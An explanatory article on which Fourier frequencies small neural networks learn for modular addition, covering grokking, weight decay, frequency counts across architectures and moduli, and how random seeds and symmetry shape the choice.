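# Which Frequencies Neural Networks Use for Modular Addition, and Why

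## What is a key frequency, and why is there a choice?

Modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Small neural networks can learn modular addition from examples, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct a network's procedure from its weights. A trained network places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. When p is an odd prime, there are (p − 1)/2 ways to arrange the numbers around the circle, one for each "frequency", and in principle any one of them is enough to get every sum right. Some networks learn a handful of these circles, and others learn all of them.

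### The task, grokking and weight decay

A network receives two integers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must pick c = (a + b) mod p from p possible answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives p² = 12,769 possible input pairs. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Memorizing the training pairs does not help with the others, so test accuracy shows whether the network has learned a rule.

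In these runs, the networks had memorized their training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Definitions vary a little, but *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy has reached 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw the circles growing from about epoch 1,400 onwards, while test accuracy was still low.

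Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks every weight, strongly affects the delay. With weight decay, a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization. But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a simpler network by plain gradient descent with no regularization, and it still grokked. Regularization made it grok sooner and with less data.

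The amount of decay matters too. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 80% of the table after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. With no decay, the network memorized all the training labels, including the false ones, and failed on the test pairs. With a decay of 0.0001 it reached good test accuracy, with 0.0005 it also dropped the false labels, and with 0.001 training failed to converge. Wang and colleagues interpret decay as a survival threshold, where neurons shrink away if their weights do not grow fast enough.

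The choice of frequencies does not depend on grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, their networks generalized at once and still used circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs most of its experiments on the complete table, with no test pairs held back.

### Finding circles in the weights

The circle of frequency k puts the number t at angle 2πkt/p, or the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)). For p = 13, frequency 1 puts the numbers around the circle in their usual order. At frequency 5, each number lies five thirteenths of a turn beyond the previous one, so the order becomes 0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1, 9, 4, 12, 7, 2, 10, 5. Neighbours now differ by 8 modulo 13, because 5 × 8 = 40 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13, so adding 8 moves a number one thirteenth of a turn. Frequency 8 gives the same order in the opposite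 direction. In general, k and p − k give the same order in opposite directions, so the distinct frequencies run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, which gives 6 for p = 13 and 56 for p = 113.

A tool called the discrete Fourier transform detects these circles. Take one hidden neuron and list its weights from the p possible values of an input, u(0), …, u(p − 1). For each frequency k, compute

û(k) = Σ u(x) · e^(−2πikx/p), summed over x = 0, …, p − 1.

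The size of this complex number is the Fourier strength of frequency k in the weight vector. Its angle is the phase, which determines where the wave peaks. The p weights exactly equal a constant plus (p − 1)/2 cosine waves, each with its own strength and phase.

Random initial weights contain every frequency at roughly similar strength. After training, one frequency usually dominates each neuron. Wang and colleagues measure this dominance with a sparsity score, which is the dominant frequency's share of the total squared strength, excluding the constant. For p = 13, the score is 1/6 if all six frequencies are equally strong and 1 if the weights contain only one frequency.

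Wang and colleagues derive the network's use of waves from the training table. For a fixed a, the table maps each b to b shifted by a. Shifts can be applied in any order with the same result, so they share one set of eigenvectors, patterns that a shift only multiplies by a number. These eigenvectors are the Fourier waves. It follows that the different frequencies inside a neuron grow almost independently as long as the weights are small.

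A frequency can have a large Fourier strength without the network relying on it. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the input weights had noticeable strength at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any of the five from the network's output greatly increased the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimize. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. A key frequency is one that is strong in the weights and whose removal damages performance.

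### How a network scores an answer

Here is the calculation at a single frequency k, as Nanda and colleagues reconstructed it.

1. The network turns a and b into the cosines and sines of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching rule for sines.
3. For each candidate answer c it turns back by the angle of c, which leaves the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

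The score is 1 when c is the right answer. Adding p to a number moves it by k whole turns, so reducing mod p needs no separate step.

Step 2 needs multiplication, which a purely linear layer cannot do. In a network with one hidden layer the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron, has to supply it. Gromov worked this out for neurons that square their input. Such a neuron computes

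(cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂))².

Expanding the square produces a term cos(2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂). If the neuron's output weights form a wave whose phase matches φ₁ + φ₂, the score from step 3 appears. The unwanted terms have leftover phases and average out over many neurons with different phases. When both inputs share the same weights, as in the networks of He and colleagues, the matching output phase is twice the input phase. In their formula, each neuron's contribution also has an unwanted factor of cos²(πk(a − b)/p), so it nearly vanishes when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle.

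A network with K key frequencies adds up their scores:

score of c ≈ Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and Aₖ is the weight that the network gives to frequency k. These raw scores are the logits, which a final step called the softmax turns into probabilities. With only five cosines, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits of the main network of Nanda and colleagues.

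The margin measures how strongly a network favors the correct answer over the wrong ones. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines it for one input pair as the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one, and for a whole dataset as the smallest such gap. Sager and colleagues report the average gap instead, so their margins are not comparable. Margins are only meaningful at a fixed total weight size, because in a network with squaring neurons, doubling every weight multiplies every logit, and therefore the margin, by eight without changing how the network computes the answer.

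### Why any single frequency would do

Morwani and colleagues note that, for prime p and any k that is not a multiple of p, the candidate c with the highest value of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is always the correct sum. This is because the cosine reaches 1 only if p divides k(a + b − c), and since p is prime and does not divide k, it must then divide a + b − c.

For p = 13, frequencies 1 and 5 give these scores to a candidate that misses the right answer by a given distance in either direction:

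| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 |
| Frequency 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |

Both rows hold the same seven values in a different order. For example, 9 + 7 is 3 mod 13. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 2 and 4 at frequency 1, and 8 and 11 at frequency 5. Both frequencies give these wrong answers a score of 0.89, so the correct answer leads by the same margin, 1 − cos(2π/13), or about 0.11.

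This works for every frequency because multiplying all the numbers by k, mod p, only relabels the points of the circle. Distinct numbers stay distinct, and addition is preserved because k(a + b) = ka + kb. If each number t in a network that uses frequency 1 is given the weights that belonged to 5t, both as input and as output, the network then uses frequency 5. Its weights are the same but in a different order, so its total weight size, accuracy and margin don't change. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this to compare neurons in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They relabel each neuron's inputs so that its frequency becomes 1, and neurons from quite different architectures then look alike.

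The symmetry holds only if k and the modulus have no common factor, which is always the case when the modulus is prime. In an example that McCracken and colleagues draw, with modulus 66 and frequency 11, the 66 numbers land on six points, with eleven numbers at each. The circle can therefore show only a sum's remainder after division by 6.

A single frequency is enough to get every answer right, but the correct answer scores higher than the closest wrong one by only 1 − cos(2π/p). This margin shrinks roughly as 2π²/p² and is about 0.0015 at p = 113. Summing the contributions of several frequencies widens it. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency networks only rarely, and only at extreme training settings.

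So the full addition table gives no reason to prefer frequency 14 to frequency 15, and something else must break the tie in a particular run. One candidate is the random initial weights, which always contain a little more of some frequencies than of others. Another is the training sample, because relabelling 30% of the table generally gives a different 30%, even though relabelling the complete table gives back the same table.

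### Two families of network

Experiments on frequency choice mostly use one of two designs. The simpler one has a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs, meaning that each number is entered as a list of p digits, all 0 except for a single 1. Each hidden neuron therefore has its own weight for each number. Gromov's network has this design, with 2p inputs, p outputs and no biases (constant offsets). Morwani, Wang, He and their colleagues also use this design.

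Theorists like this design because squaring neurons make it solvable on paper. Experimenters more often use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. The two are similar enough that when He et al. trained a network with ReLU neurons and then swapped in squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed perfect without further training.

In the second design, the hidden neurons receive the numbers only through a shared trainable embedding, a learned table that turns each number into a vector. The best-known example is the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input, turns each into a vector of 128 entries, combines the vectors with four attention heads (units that move information between positions in the input), and passes the result through 512 ReLU neurons. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and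 colleagues, 2024) uses a network without attention, which joins the vectors of a and b end to end and feeds them to two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The paper measures a frequency by applying the Fourier transform to each column of the embedding and adding up the squared strengths at that frequency.

The one-hot networks with one hidden layer tend to keep every frequency, while the networks with embeddings tend to keep only a few. The embedding cannot be the whole explanation, because McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer to a one-hot network also sharply reduces the number of frequencies. The one-hot network of Sager and colleagues, which has two hidden layers, also relies on a small set.

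### One neuron's frequency and the network's set

The question of which frequency an individual neuron ends up with is easily confused with that of which set of frequencies the whole network keeps.

In both families, individual neurons seem to respond mostly to one frequency. He et al., using p = 23 and one-hot inputs, found that each of their network's 512 neurons had learned a single frequency. In Nanda et al.'s transformer, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. The two networks differ in how many frequencies their neurons cover in total. He et al.'s network used all 11 available frequencies, while Nanda et al.'s used only five of 56.

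Explaining how a single neuron gets its frequency might therefore be enough for the first network. If 512 neurons each had a frequency drawn independently at random from 11, they would almost certainly cover all 11. But 433 neurons with frequencies drawn independently and evenly from 56 would not use only five between them. In the transformer, something has to make the neurons' frequencies depend on one another, or bias them all towards the same few.

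## How many frequencies do trained networks use?

The transformer with five frequencies out of 56 and the one-hot network with all 11 are both typical of their families. Networks with a trainable embedding mostly use three to eight frequencies, and this number grows only slowly with the modulus. One-hot networks with a single hidden layer use all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Papers differ in what they count as using a frequency, but this usually changes the total by only one or two.

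### How researchers count frequencies

The simplest way to count the frequencies a network uses is to look at its embedding. Ding and colleagues compute the Fourier strength of every frequency in the embedding at the end of training and count the ones that stand out, which is easy in their networks because most frequencies have shrunk to almost nothing by then. But the embedding only shows which frequencies enter the network, and the later layers may hardly use one of them, as with the sixth frequency in the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

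Nanda and colleagues therefore count frequencies at the output end of the network, in the neuron-to-logit map. This matrix shows how strongly each hidden neuron raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer. Each neuron has one entry per answer from 0 to p − 1, so the Fourier transform works here too. In the main transformer, only the five key frequencies have noticeable strength in this matrix, and waves at those five frequencies reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size.

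The rank of the same matrix, which is its number of independent directions, provides a check on the count. A wave with an arbitrary phase is a mixture of a cosine and a sine, so each frequency takes up two directions. With K frequencies, the matrix should therefore have a rank of about 2K. The main transformer's matrix has a rank of about 10, which corresponds to about five frequencies.

To count frequencies, McCracken and colleagues apply the Fourier transform to each neuron's preactivation, the sum that enters the ReLU, and group neurons with the same dominant frequency into clusters. K is the number of different frequencies among the clusters.

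None of these measurements shows that a network's answers depend on a frequency, so researchers also run removal tests. When Nanda and colleagues repeated theirs on four more networks, deleting all the key frequencies raised the test loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss, so the networks didn't need anything else.

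### Transformers and perceptrons with embeddings

Nanda and colleagues trained the main transformer and four others with the same settings but different random seeds. The other four had three or four key frequencies each, so the main transformer, which is the best-known example, is at the high end of the group.

The paper's appendix repeats the analysis for other setups. One-layer transformers trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs had between two and five key frequencies, with no clear trend as the data increased. Five two-layer transformers had three to five. Five networks trained at p = 53, where 26 frequencies are available, had three or four, and five trained at p = 109, where 54 are available, had four or five. Altogether, the paper lists key frequencies for 26 networks trained with weight decay. Of these, 21 had three or four key frequencies, four had five, and one had two.

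The counts were higher when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Three networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 had eight or nine key frequencies, and three with a rate of 0.5 had five to seven. The paper suggests that dropout requires redundancy and that these networks may also have needed more training.

Ding and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of fully connected layers, with an embedding of 128 entries per number. After 30,000 training steps on 80% of the pairs at p = 59, with a weight decay of 0.5, three to five of the 29 available frequencies remained. This is about the same count as in the main transformer, even though these networks have no attention, about half as many available frequencies and a much larger share of the pairs to train on.

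### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each item. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one on addition modulo 113, with a trainable embedding and a hidden state of 256 numbers. The training set was 30% of the pairs, as in the work of Nanda and colleagues. Test loss reached zero after around 4,000 epochs.

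This network used six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The same six dominated the embedding, the hidden states and the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the hidden state into logits. The embedding and unembedding have separate weights, so the design doesn't force them to use the same frequencies. Rangamani found that the network needed only 12 independent directions in the unembedding to keep perfect accuracy, and that these formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Other runs, trained on 30% to 70% of the input pairs, used six to eight frequencies and always needed twice as many directions as frequencies.

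Removing any single frequency from the unembedding hardly affected the answers. Accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher in all six cases. Rangamani then removed the frequencies cumulatively:

| Frequencies removed | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 4 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 1 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0 | 0.885% |

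The last figure is chance level, 1 in 113. The network fails completely when all six frequencies are removed, but removing any one of them causes no clear drop in accuracy because the others compensate. A test that removed frequencies one at a time would therefore find no key frequencies in this network.

Nanda and colleagues did see a large effect from removing single frequencies, but they measured the loss. The loss is a more sensitive test than accuracy because it rises as soon as the correct answer's lead shrinks, even if no wrong answer overtakes it and accuracy stays the same. The two results are therefore compatible.

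### Growth with the modulus

If networks used a fixed share of the available frequencies, K would grow roughly tenfold when the modulus grew tenfold. McCracken and colleagues tested this by training perceptrons at 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and two kinds of transformer at 16 moduli from 7 to 4,013. The "clock" transformer learns how much attention to give each input, while the "pizza" transformer uses fixed, uniform attention. The moduli include primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors.

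In all three architectures, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus grew. McCracken and colleagues describe the R² of the fits (how closely the curve follows the data) as very high and the standard deviations as low. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the modulus adds the same number of frequencies while the number available doubles, so the share in use becomes tiny at large moduli. The curve matches their theorem that logarithmically many frequencies are enough for a comfortable margin.

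In a larger experiment in the paper's appendix, McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons from 100,000 random seeds at moduli 89 and 91, and each frequency appeared about 10,000 times. Modulus 91 has 45 available frequencies, so each network used about 4.5 on average. The natural logarithm of 91 is also about 4.5, but the theory does not predict this exact value because it leaves the constant in front of the logarithm open.

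The small moduli are weak evidence that the number of frequencies a network uses grows logarithmically with the modulus. Only one frequency exists at modulus 3, two at modulus 5 and three at modulus 7, so a network that used every frequency would use about as many as logarithmic growth predicts. The large moduli are more informative because many more frequencies are available, with 2,499 at modulus 4,999.

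But other settings changed along with the modulus. For the perceptrons, McCracken and colleagues reduced weight decay from 0.005 at the smallest modulus to 0.0000005 at the largest, and the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001. They used eight hidden neurons per unit of the modulus, so the number of neurons grew from 24 to nearly 40,000. In the transformers, the embedding grew with the modulus. Some of these settings themselves affect the count, so the curve does not isolate the effect of the modulus. A good logarithmic fit also does not rule out every other slowly rising curve.

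Ding and colleagues tested a narrower range of moduli, but their comparison is cleaner because they held the embedding dimension fixed while varying p. Over 100 random trials, the average number of surviving frequencies still rose with p. When they included composite moduli, from 17 to 97, the counts varied more but still tended upwards. Nanda and colleagues' transformers fit the same pattern, averaging 3.2 key frequencies at p = 53 and 4.2 at p = 109, although the networks needed five times as much weight decay to generalize at the smaller modulus. So the number of frequencies does seem to depend on the modulus itself, but exactly how it grows is less certain.

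A shortage of neurons does not explain the small counts. At modulus 91, McCracken and colleagues widened the hidden layer from 128 to 8,196 neurons, and the wider networks learned fewer frequencies on average. They say they do not fully understand why. They also trained 500 networks per architecture at each of the moduli 59 and 66, and found that the number of neurons in a cluster can depend on its frequency. At modulus 66, the clusters for frequencies 22 and 33 had far fewer neurons than the others. Both frequencies divide 66, so their circles have only three and two points, respectively.

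### Networks that keep every frequency

He and colleagues give the clearest example of a network that uses every available frequency. Their one-hot network at p = 23 had 512 neurons for 11 frequencies, or about 47 per frequency. After training, the neurons' waves were all nearly the same size, so none of the 11 frequencies was present only as a faint trace. The same patterns appeared for other values of p, as long as the network was wide enough and training worked properly.

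For p = 71, where 35 frequencies are available, the evidence from Morwani and colleagues is less direct. They trained a one-hot network with squaring neurons and showed that its margin approached the largest value possible under their measure of weight size. According to their theorem, a network can reach that value only if it has at least one neuron for every frequency. The neurons of a ReLU network they trained at the same modulus also showed single-frequency waves, but the theorem does not cover ReLU.

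These two moduli are smaller than 113, and the researchers used different methods from those who studied transformers. McCracken and colleagues removed both differences by training one-hot and embedding perceptrons at the same moduli, 59 to 66, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and the same weight decay and learning rate. The one-hot networks with one hidden layer learned the full set of frequencies, and the others learned far fewer, so the differences in modulus and method do not explain the gap between the two families.

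| Network | Source | Modulus | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 30% of pairs | Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 56 | 3–5 |
| One-layer transformer, 40–90% of pairs | Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 56 | 2–5 |
| Two-layer transformer | Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 56 | 3–5 |
| One-layer transformer | Nanda and colleagues | 53 | 26 | 3–4 |
| One-layer transformer | Nanda and colleagues | 109 | 54 | 4–5 |
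| One-layer transformer with dropout, no weight decay | Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 56 | 5–9 |
| Perceptron with embedding, two hidden layers | Ding and colleagues | 59 | 29 | 3–5 |
| Perceptron with embedding | McCracken and colleagues | 91 | 45 | about 4.5 on average |
| Recurrent network with embedding | Rangamani | 113 | 56 | 6–8 |
| One-hot, one hidden layer | McCracken and colleagues | 59–66 | 29–33 | all |
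| One-hot, one hidden layer | Morwani and colleagues | 71 | 35 | all (inferred from the margin) |
| One-hot, one hidden layer | He and colleagues | 23 | 11 | all |

### Where the count is uncertain

A count of four could reasonably be three or five, which matters when comparing sparse networks with each other. The uncertainty is too small to affect the contrast with the full networks, where the count is 56.

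The count depends partly on how strong a frequency must be to be included. Nanda and colleagues keep the frequencies with "nontrivial" coefficients, and Ding and colleagues those with "significant" signals, but neither paper gives a numerical cutoff. Ding and colleagues also square the Fourier strength, so a frequency one-tenth as strong as the strongest appears one-hundredth as strong in their measure and is easier to dismiss. The cutoff and scale make little difference when the weaker frequencies have decayed to almost zero, but they can matter otherwise.

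The single network with two key frequencies is a doubtful case. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 80% of the pairs and list only frequencies 38 and 41. Cosines at those two frequencies explain 64% of the variation in its logits, compared with 84% to 99% for the other networks trained with weight decay, yet its test loss was very low. Either the network has weaker frequencies that the list leaves out, or its logits deviate from a simple sum of cosines in some other way. The same uncertainty applies to the networks with a dropout rate of 0.2, where eight or nine frequencies explain only 71% to 74% of the variation in the logits.

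Some neurons combine several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found such neurons, which they call fine-tuning neurons, in about a quarter of their runs at modulus 91. The frequencies in each one are all multiples of a single number, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. One of their example networks has four clusters, with main frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42. The last cluster consists of four fine-tuning neurons, and deleting all four barely changes the accuracy. This network has K = 4 if we count every cluster's dominant frequency, but K = 3 if we count only those whose removal noticeably changes the accuracy.

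To find these neurons automatically, McCracken and colleagues looked for Fourier strengths between 7.5 and 30. An ordinary neuron has a single peak above 60, and its other strengths are usually below 4. But a frequency from one cluster can leak into the neurons of another through the shared embedding, so some ordinary neurons also have strengths between 7.5 and 30. The researchers describe the resulting counts as approximations. Weak secondary peaks also appear in ordinary neurons, mostly in narrow networks, and fade as the hidden layer gets wider.

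Leakage also complicates removal tests. Rangamani could delete one frequency at a time from the unembedding, where each pair of directions belongs to a single frequency. In the earlier layers, directions mix several frequencies. For example, one direction in the embedding combines frequencies 47 and 29. Deleting every direction related to one frequency in these layers also weakens others, so a drop in accuracy would not show which frequency was responsible.

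The count also depends on the stage of training, because the weak frequencies take time to disappear. In Nanda and colleagues' main transformer, the Fourier strengths became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when test accuracy also rose. At epoch 9,000, the set of frequencies would be much less clear-cut.

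## Do different random seeds pick different frequencies?

A sparse network usually learns a different set of frequencies with each new random seed, the number that determines random parts of training such as the initial weights and often the sample of training pairs. When the modulus is prime, a symmetry argument shows that no frequency has an advantage across many seeds. Composite moduli, uneven input encodings and a fixed order of training pairs can all break this symmetry.

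One-hot networks with a single hidden layer keep every frequency whatever the seed. For them, the seed only changes which neurons get which frequency.

### Why prime moduli have no favourite frequency

The relabelling that moves a trained network from one frequency to another also works on a whole training run. For any m from 1 to p − 1, we can build a second run from the first as follows.

1. Give each number t the initial weights that mt had in the first run, both as an input and as a possible answer. If the initial weights of different numbers are independent draws from one distribution, the second starting point is exactly as probable as the first.
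2. Include the pair (a, b) in the training set if the first run included (ma, mb). A random sample is equally likely to produce either training set. The answers still match, because relabelling preserves addition.
3. Train both networks. The usual training rules treat all numbers alike, so each update in the second run is a relabelled copy of the update in the first.

A wave cos(2πkt/p) in the first network becomes cos(2πkmt/p) in the second, so frequency k becomes frequency mk. For every run that ends up using frequency k, there is therefore an equally probable run that ends up using mk. Because p is prime, k can be turned into any other frequency by choosing a suitable m, so all frequencies must be equally likely. If networks at p = 113 use five of the 56 frequencies on average, each frequency appears in about 9% of them.

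The argument doesn't depend on the number of layers or the activation function. But it only describes an average over seeds, so the initial weights could still completely determine the outcome of any single run.

It also assumes that each run draws its own random sample of training pairs. A sample shared by every run could favour some frequencies. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports on ten networks trained with the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds. The frequency that best matched the embedding at epoch 1,000 varied from seed to seed, so the training sample cannot be the only thing that determines which frequency is favoured.

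The symmetry constrains pairs of frequencies less than it constrains single frequencies. Relabelling turns the pair k and l into mk and ml, which have the same ratio. At p = 113, the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {5, 10} are therefore equally likely to occur in a network, but {1, 3} may be more or less likely. The 1,540 possible pairs fall into 28 such groups, and the probability can differ between groups.

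These differences between pairs do not affect how many frequencies two independent runs share on average. If each run uses five of 56 frequencies, a given frequency appears in both with probability (5/56)². Adding this up over all 56 frequencies gives an average of 25/56, or about 0.45 shared frequencies. If all sets of five were equally likely, about 61% of pairs of runs would share no frequencies.

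### Frequencies from eight networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) published the key frequencies of eight networks trained at modulus 113. Four were transformers with the same design that Nanda and colleagues used, and four were perceptrons with 128 hidden neurons and a separate trainable embedding for each input.

| Network | Seed | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|
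| Transformer | 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| Transformer | 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| Transformer | 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| Transformer | 4 | 11, 12, 18 |
| Perceptron | 1 | 1, 4, 8, 11, 13, 16, 17, 22, 25, 32, 34, 44, 50 |
| Perceptron | 2 | 7, 14, 22, 24, 25, 30, 36, 41, 44, 48, 50 |
| Perceptron | 3 | 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 18, 28, 34, 37, 39, 45, 47, 52, 54, 55 |
| Perceptron | 4 | 3, 11, 22, 27, 29, 30, 34, 43, 53, 55 |

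The overlaps are close to what independent choices would give. The four transformers form six pairs, which have one shared frequency in total (56, in seeds 1 and 3), compared with an expected 1.3. The six pairs of perceptrons have 14 in total, compared with an expected 16 or so. Eight networks are too few to rule out a mild preference for certain frequencies, but they show no sign of a strong one.

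Chughtai and colleagues tested universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features when trained on similar tasks. They distinguish a strong version, in which the features are the same, from a weak version, in which networks share a general method but differ in the details. Their networks all added numbers by rotating around circles but used different circles, which supports only the weak version.

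The perceptrons have 10 to 15 key frequencies, far more than most other networks with embeddings. This may be partly because Chughtai and colleagues use a low cutoff. They count a frequency as key if its score, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), has a correlation above 0.005 with the logits.

Many of the perceptrons' frequencies are also doubles of one another. The double of k is 2k, or 113 − 2k if 2k is greater than 56. The last five frequencies that the second perceptron learned (14, 41, 44, 48 and 50) are the doubles of 7, 36, 22, 24 and 25, which it had learned earlier. The four perceptrons contain 27 such pairs in total, whereas random sets of the same sizes would contain about 10.

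The ReLU might produce these doubles. When a ReLU neuron receives waves of frequency k, its output also contains weaker waves at multiples of k. A doubled frequency could therefore appear in the logits without a strong circle of its own in the embedding.

McCracken and colleagues found the opposite pattern at modulus 91. Networks that used frequency 7 were less likely to use 14 or 42 (the paper prints 43, but its arithmetic only works for 42). Networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. In each pair, one frequency is double the other, modulo 91 and ignoring sign. McCracken and colleagues suggest that these pairs are less common because related frequencies raise the scores of the same wrong answers.

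The two results may be compatible, because the researchers measured frequencies in different parts of the network. McCracken and colleagues looked at the sums entering the neurons, before the ReLU can create doubled frequencies, while Chughtai and colleagues looked at the logits. Either way, some pairs are more common than others, which the symmetry allows.

### Histograms over many seeds

The experiment with 100,000 seeds at the prime modulus 89 is a much stricter test of whether single frequencies are equally likely, because chance alone would typically shift each frequency's count of about 10,000 by only about 100, or 1%. McCracken and colleagues describe the histogram as uniform, which the symmetry argument predicts.

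They don't identify a favoured frequency in their histograms for modulus 59 either, but this is weaker evidence because there are only 500 seeds per architecture. If each network uses about four of the 29 frequencies and all are equally likely, each frequency should appear about 70 times, give or take eight, so the bars would look uneven from chance alone.

McCracken and colleagues note that at modulus 89, 23 and 43 were the least common frequencies among fine-tuning neurons, which combine several frequencies. Since 89 is prime, the symmetry argument implies that these two should be as likely as the others in the long run, so the difference is probably chance.

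### Composite moduli

With a composite modulus n, the relabelling only works if m has no factor in common with n, since otherwise two numbers would get the same label. Such a relabelling cannot change the largest factor that a frequency shares with n. The frequencies therefore split into classes. Within a class they are all equally likely, but one class may do better than another. Modulus 66 has seven classes:

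| Frequencies | Points on the circle | Numbers at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29, 31 | 66 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26, 28, 32 | 33 | 2 |
| 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 22 | 3 |
| 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 11 | 6 |
| 11 | 6 | 11 |
| 22 | 3 | 22 |
| 33 | 2 | 33 |

McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks at this modulus, with one or four hidden layers. All the architectures favoured frequencies that put several numbers at the same point, and some of these frequencies were more common than others.

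The researchers originally expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a sum modulo 91 to be worked out from its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. Frequencies that share a factor with 91 supply these remainders. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that share no factor with the modulus. Over 100,000 seeds at modulus 91, all 45 frequencies were about equally common, even though they belong to three different classes. The symmetry does not require frequencies in different classes to be equally common, so this is a separate experimental finding.

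It is not clear why classes matter at modulus 66 but not at 91. Networks may be more likely to learn circles with very few points. Modulus 66 has circles of two, three and six points, while the smallest circle at modulus 91 has seven. However, McCracken and colleagues report that clock transformers at modulus 66 learned frequency 6, whose circle has eleven points. The training settings may also have contributed.

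Chughtai and colleagues' results at modulus 118 fit the idea that small circles have an advantage. At this modulus, frequency 59 puts all even numbers at one point and odd numbers at another, so it can only be used to tell whether the sum is even or odd. It was a key frequency in five of their eight networks. If all 59 frequencies were equally likely, it would have appeared in about one network.

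In one-hot networks, individual neurons are spread more evenly across frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier analysis to composite moduli in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that in a one-hot network with squaring neurons and an odd modulus, each neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency, including those that share a factor with the modulus. In an experiment with modulus 15 and 1,024 neurons, each frequency had nearly the same number of neurons.

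When the modulus n is even, the frequency n/2 is special because its wave alternates between two values of opposite sign. It therefore has a sign instead of the continuous phase that other waves have. Neurons at this frequency still learn a single wave in the same way as other neurons.

### Choices that are unequal from the start

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by carrying out one rearrangement after another. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on several groups. In groups generally, representations play the role of frequencies. A representation replaces each element with a matrix so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. In modular addition with an odd modulus, each frequency corresponds to a representation by 2 × 2 rotation matrices.

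The representations of S5 have different sizes, so no relabelling can make them all equivalent. Over 50 seeds, perceptrons most often learned the "sign" representation, which uses single numbers to record only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Three others appeared less often, and the one with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared.

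Factors other than size also affected which representations the networks learned. A second representation with 4 × 4 matrices appeared less often than the standard one, even though Chughtai and colleagues calculate that it performs better for the same total weight size. The set of key representations also varied between seeds, and while most networks had two, some had more.

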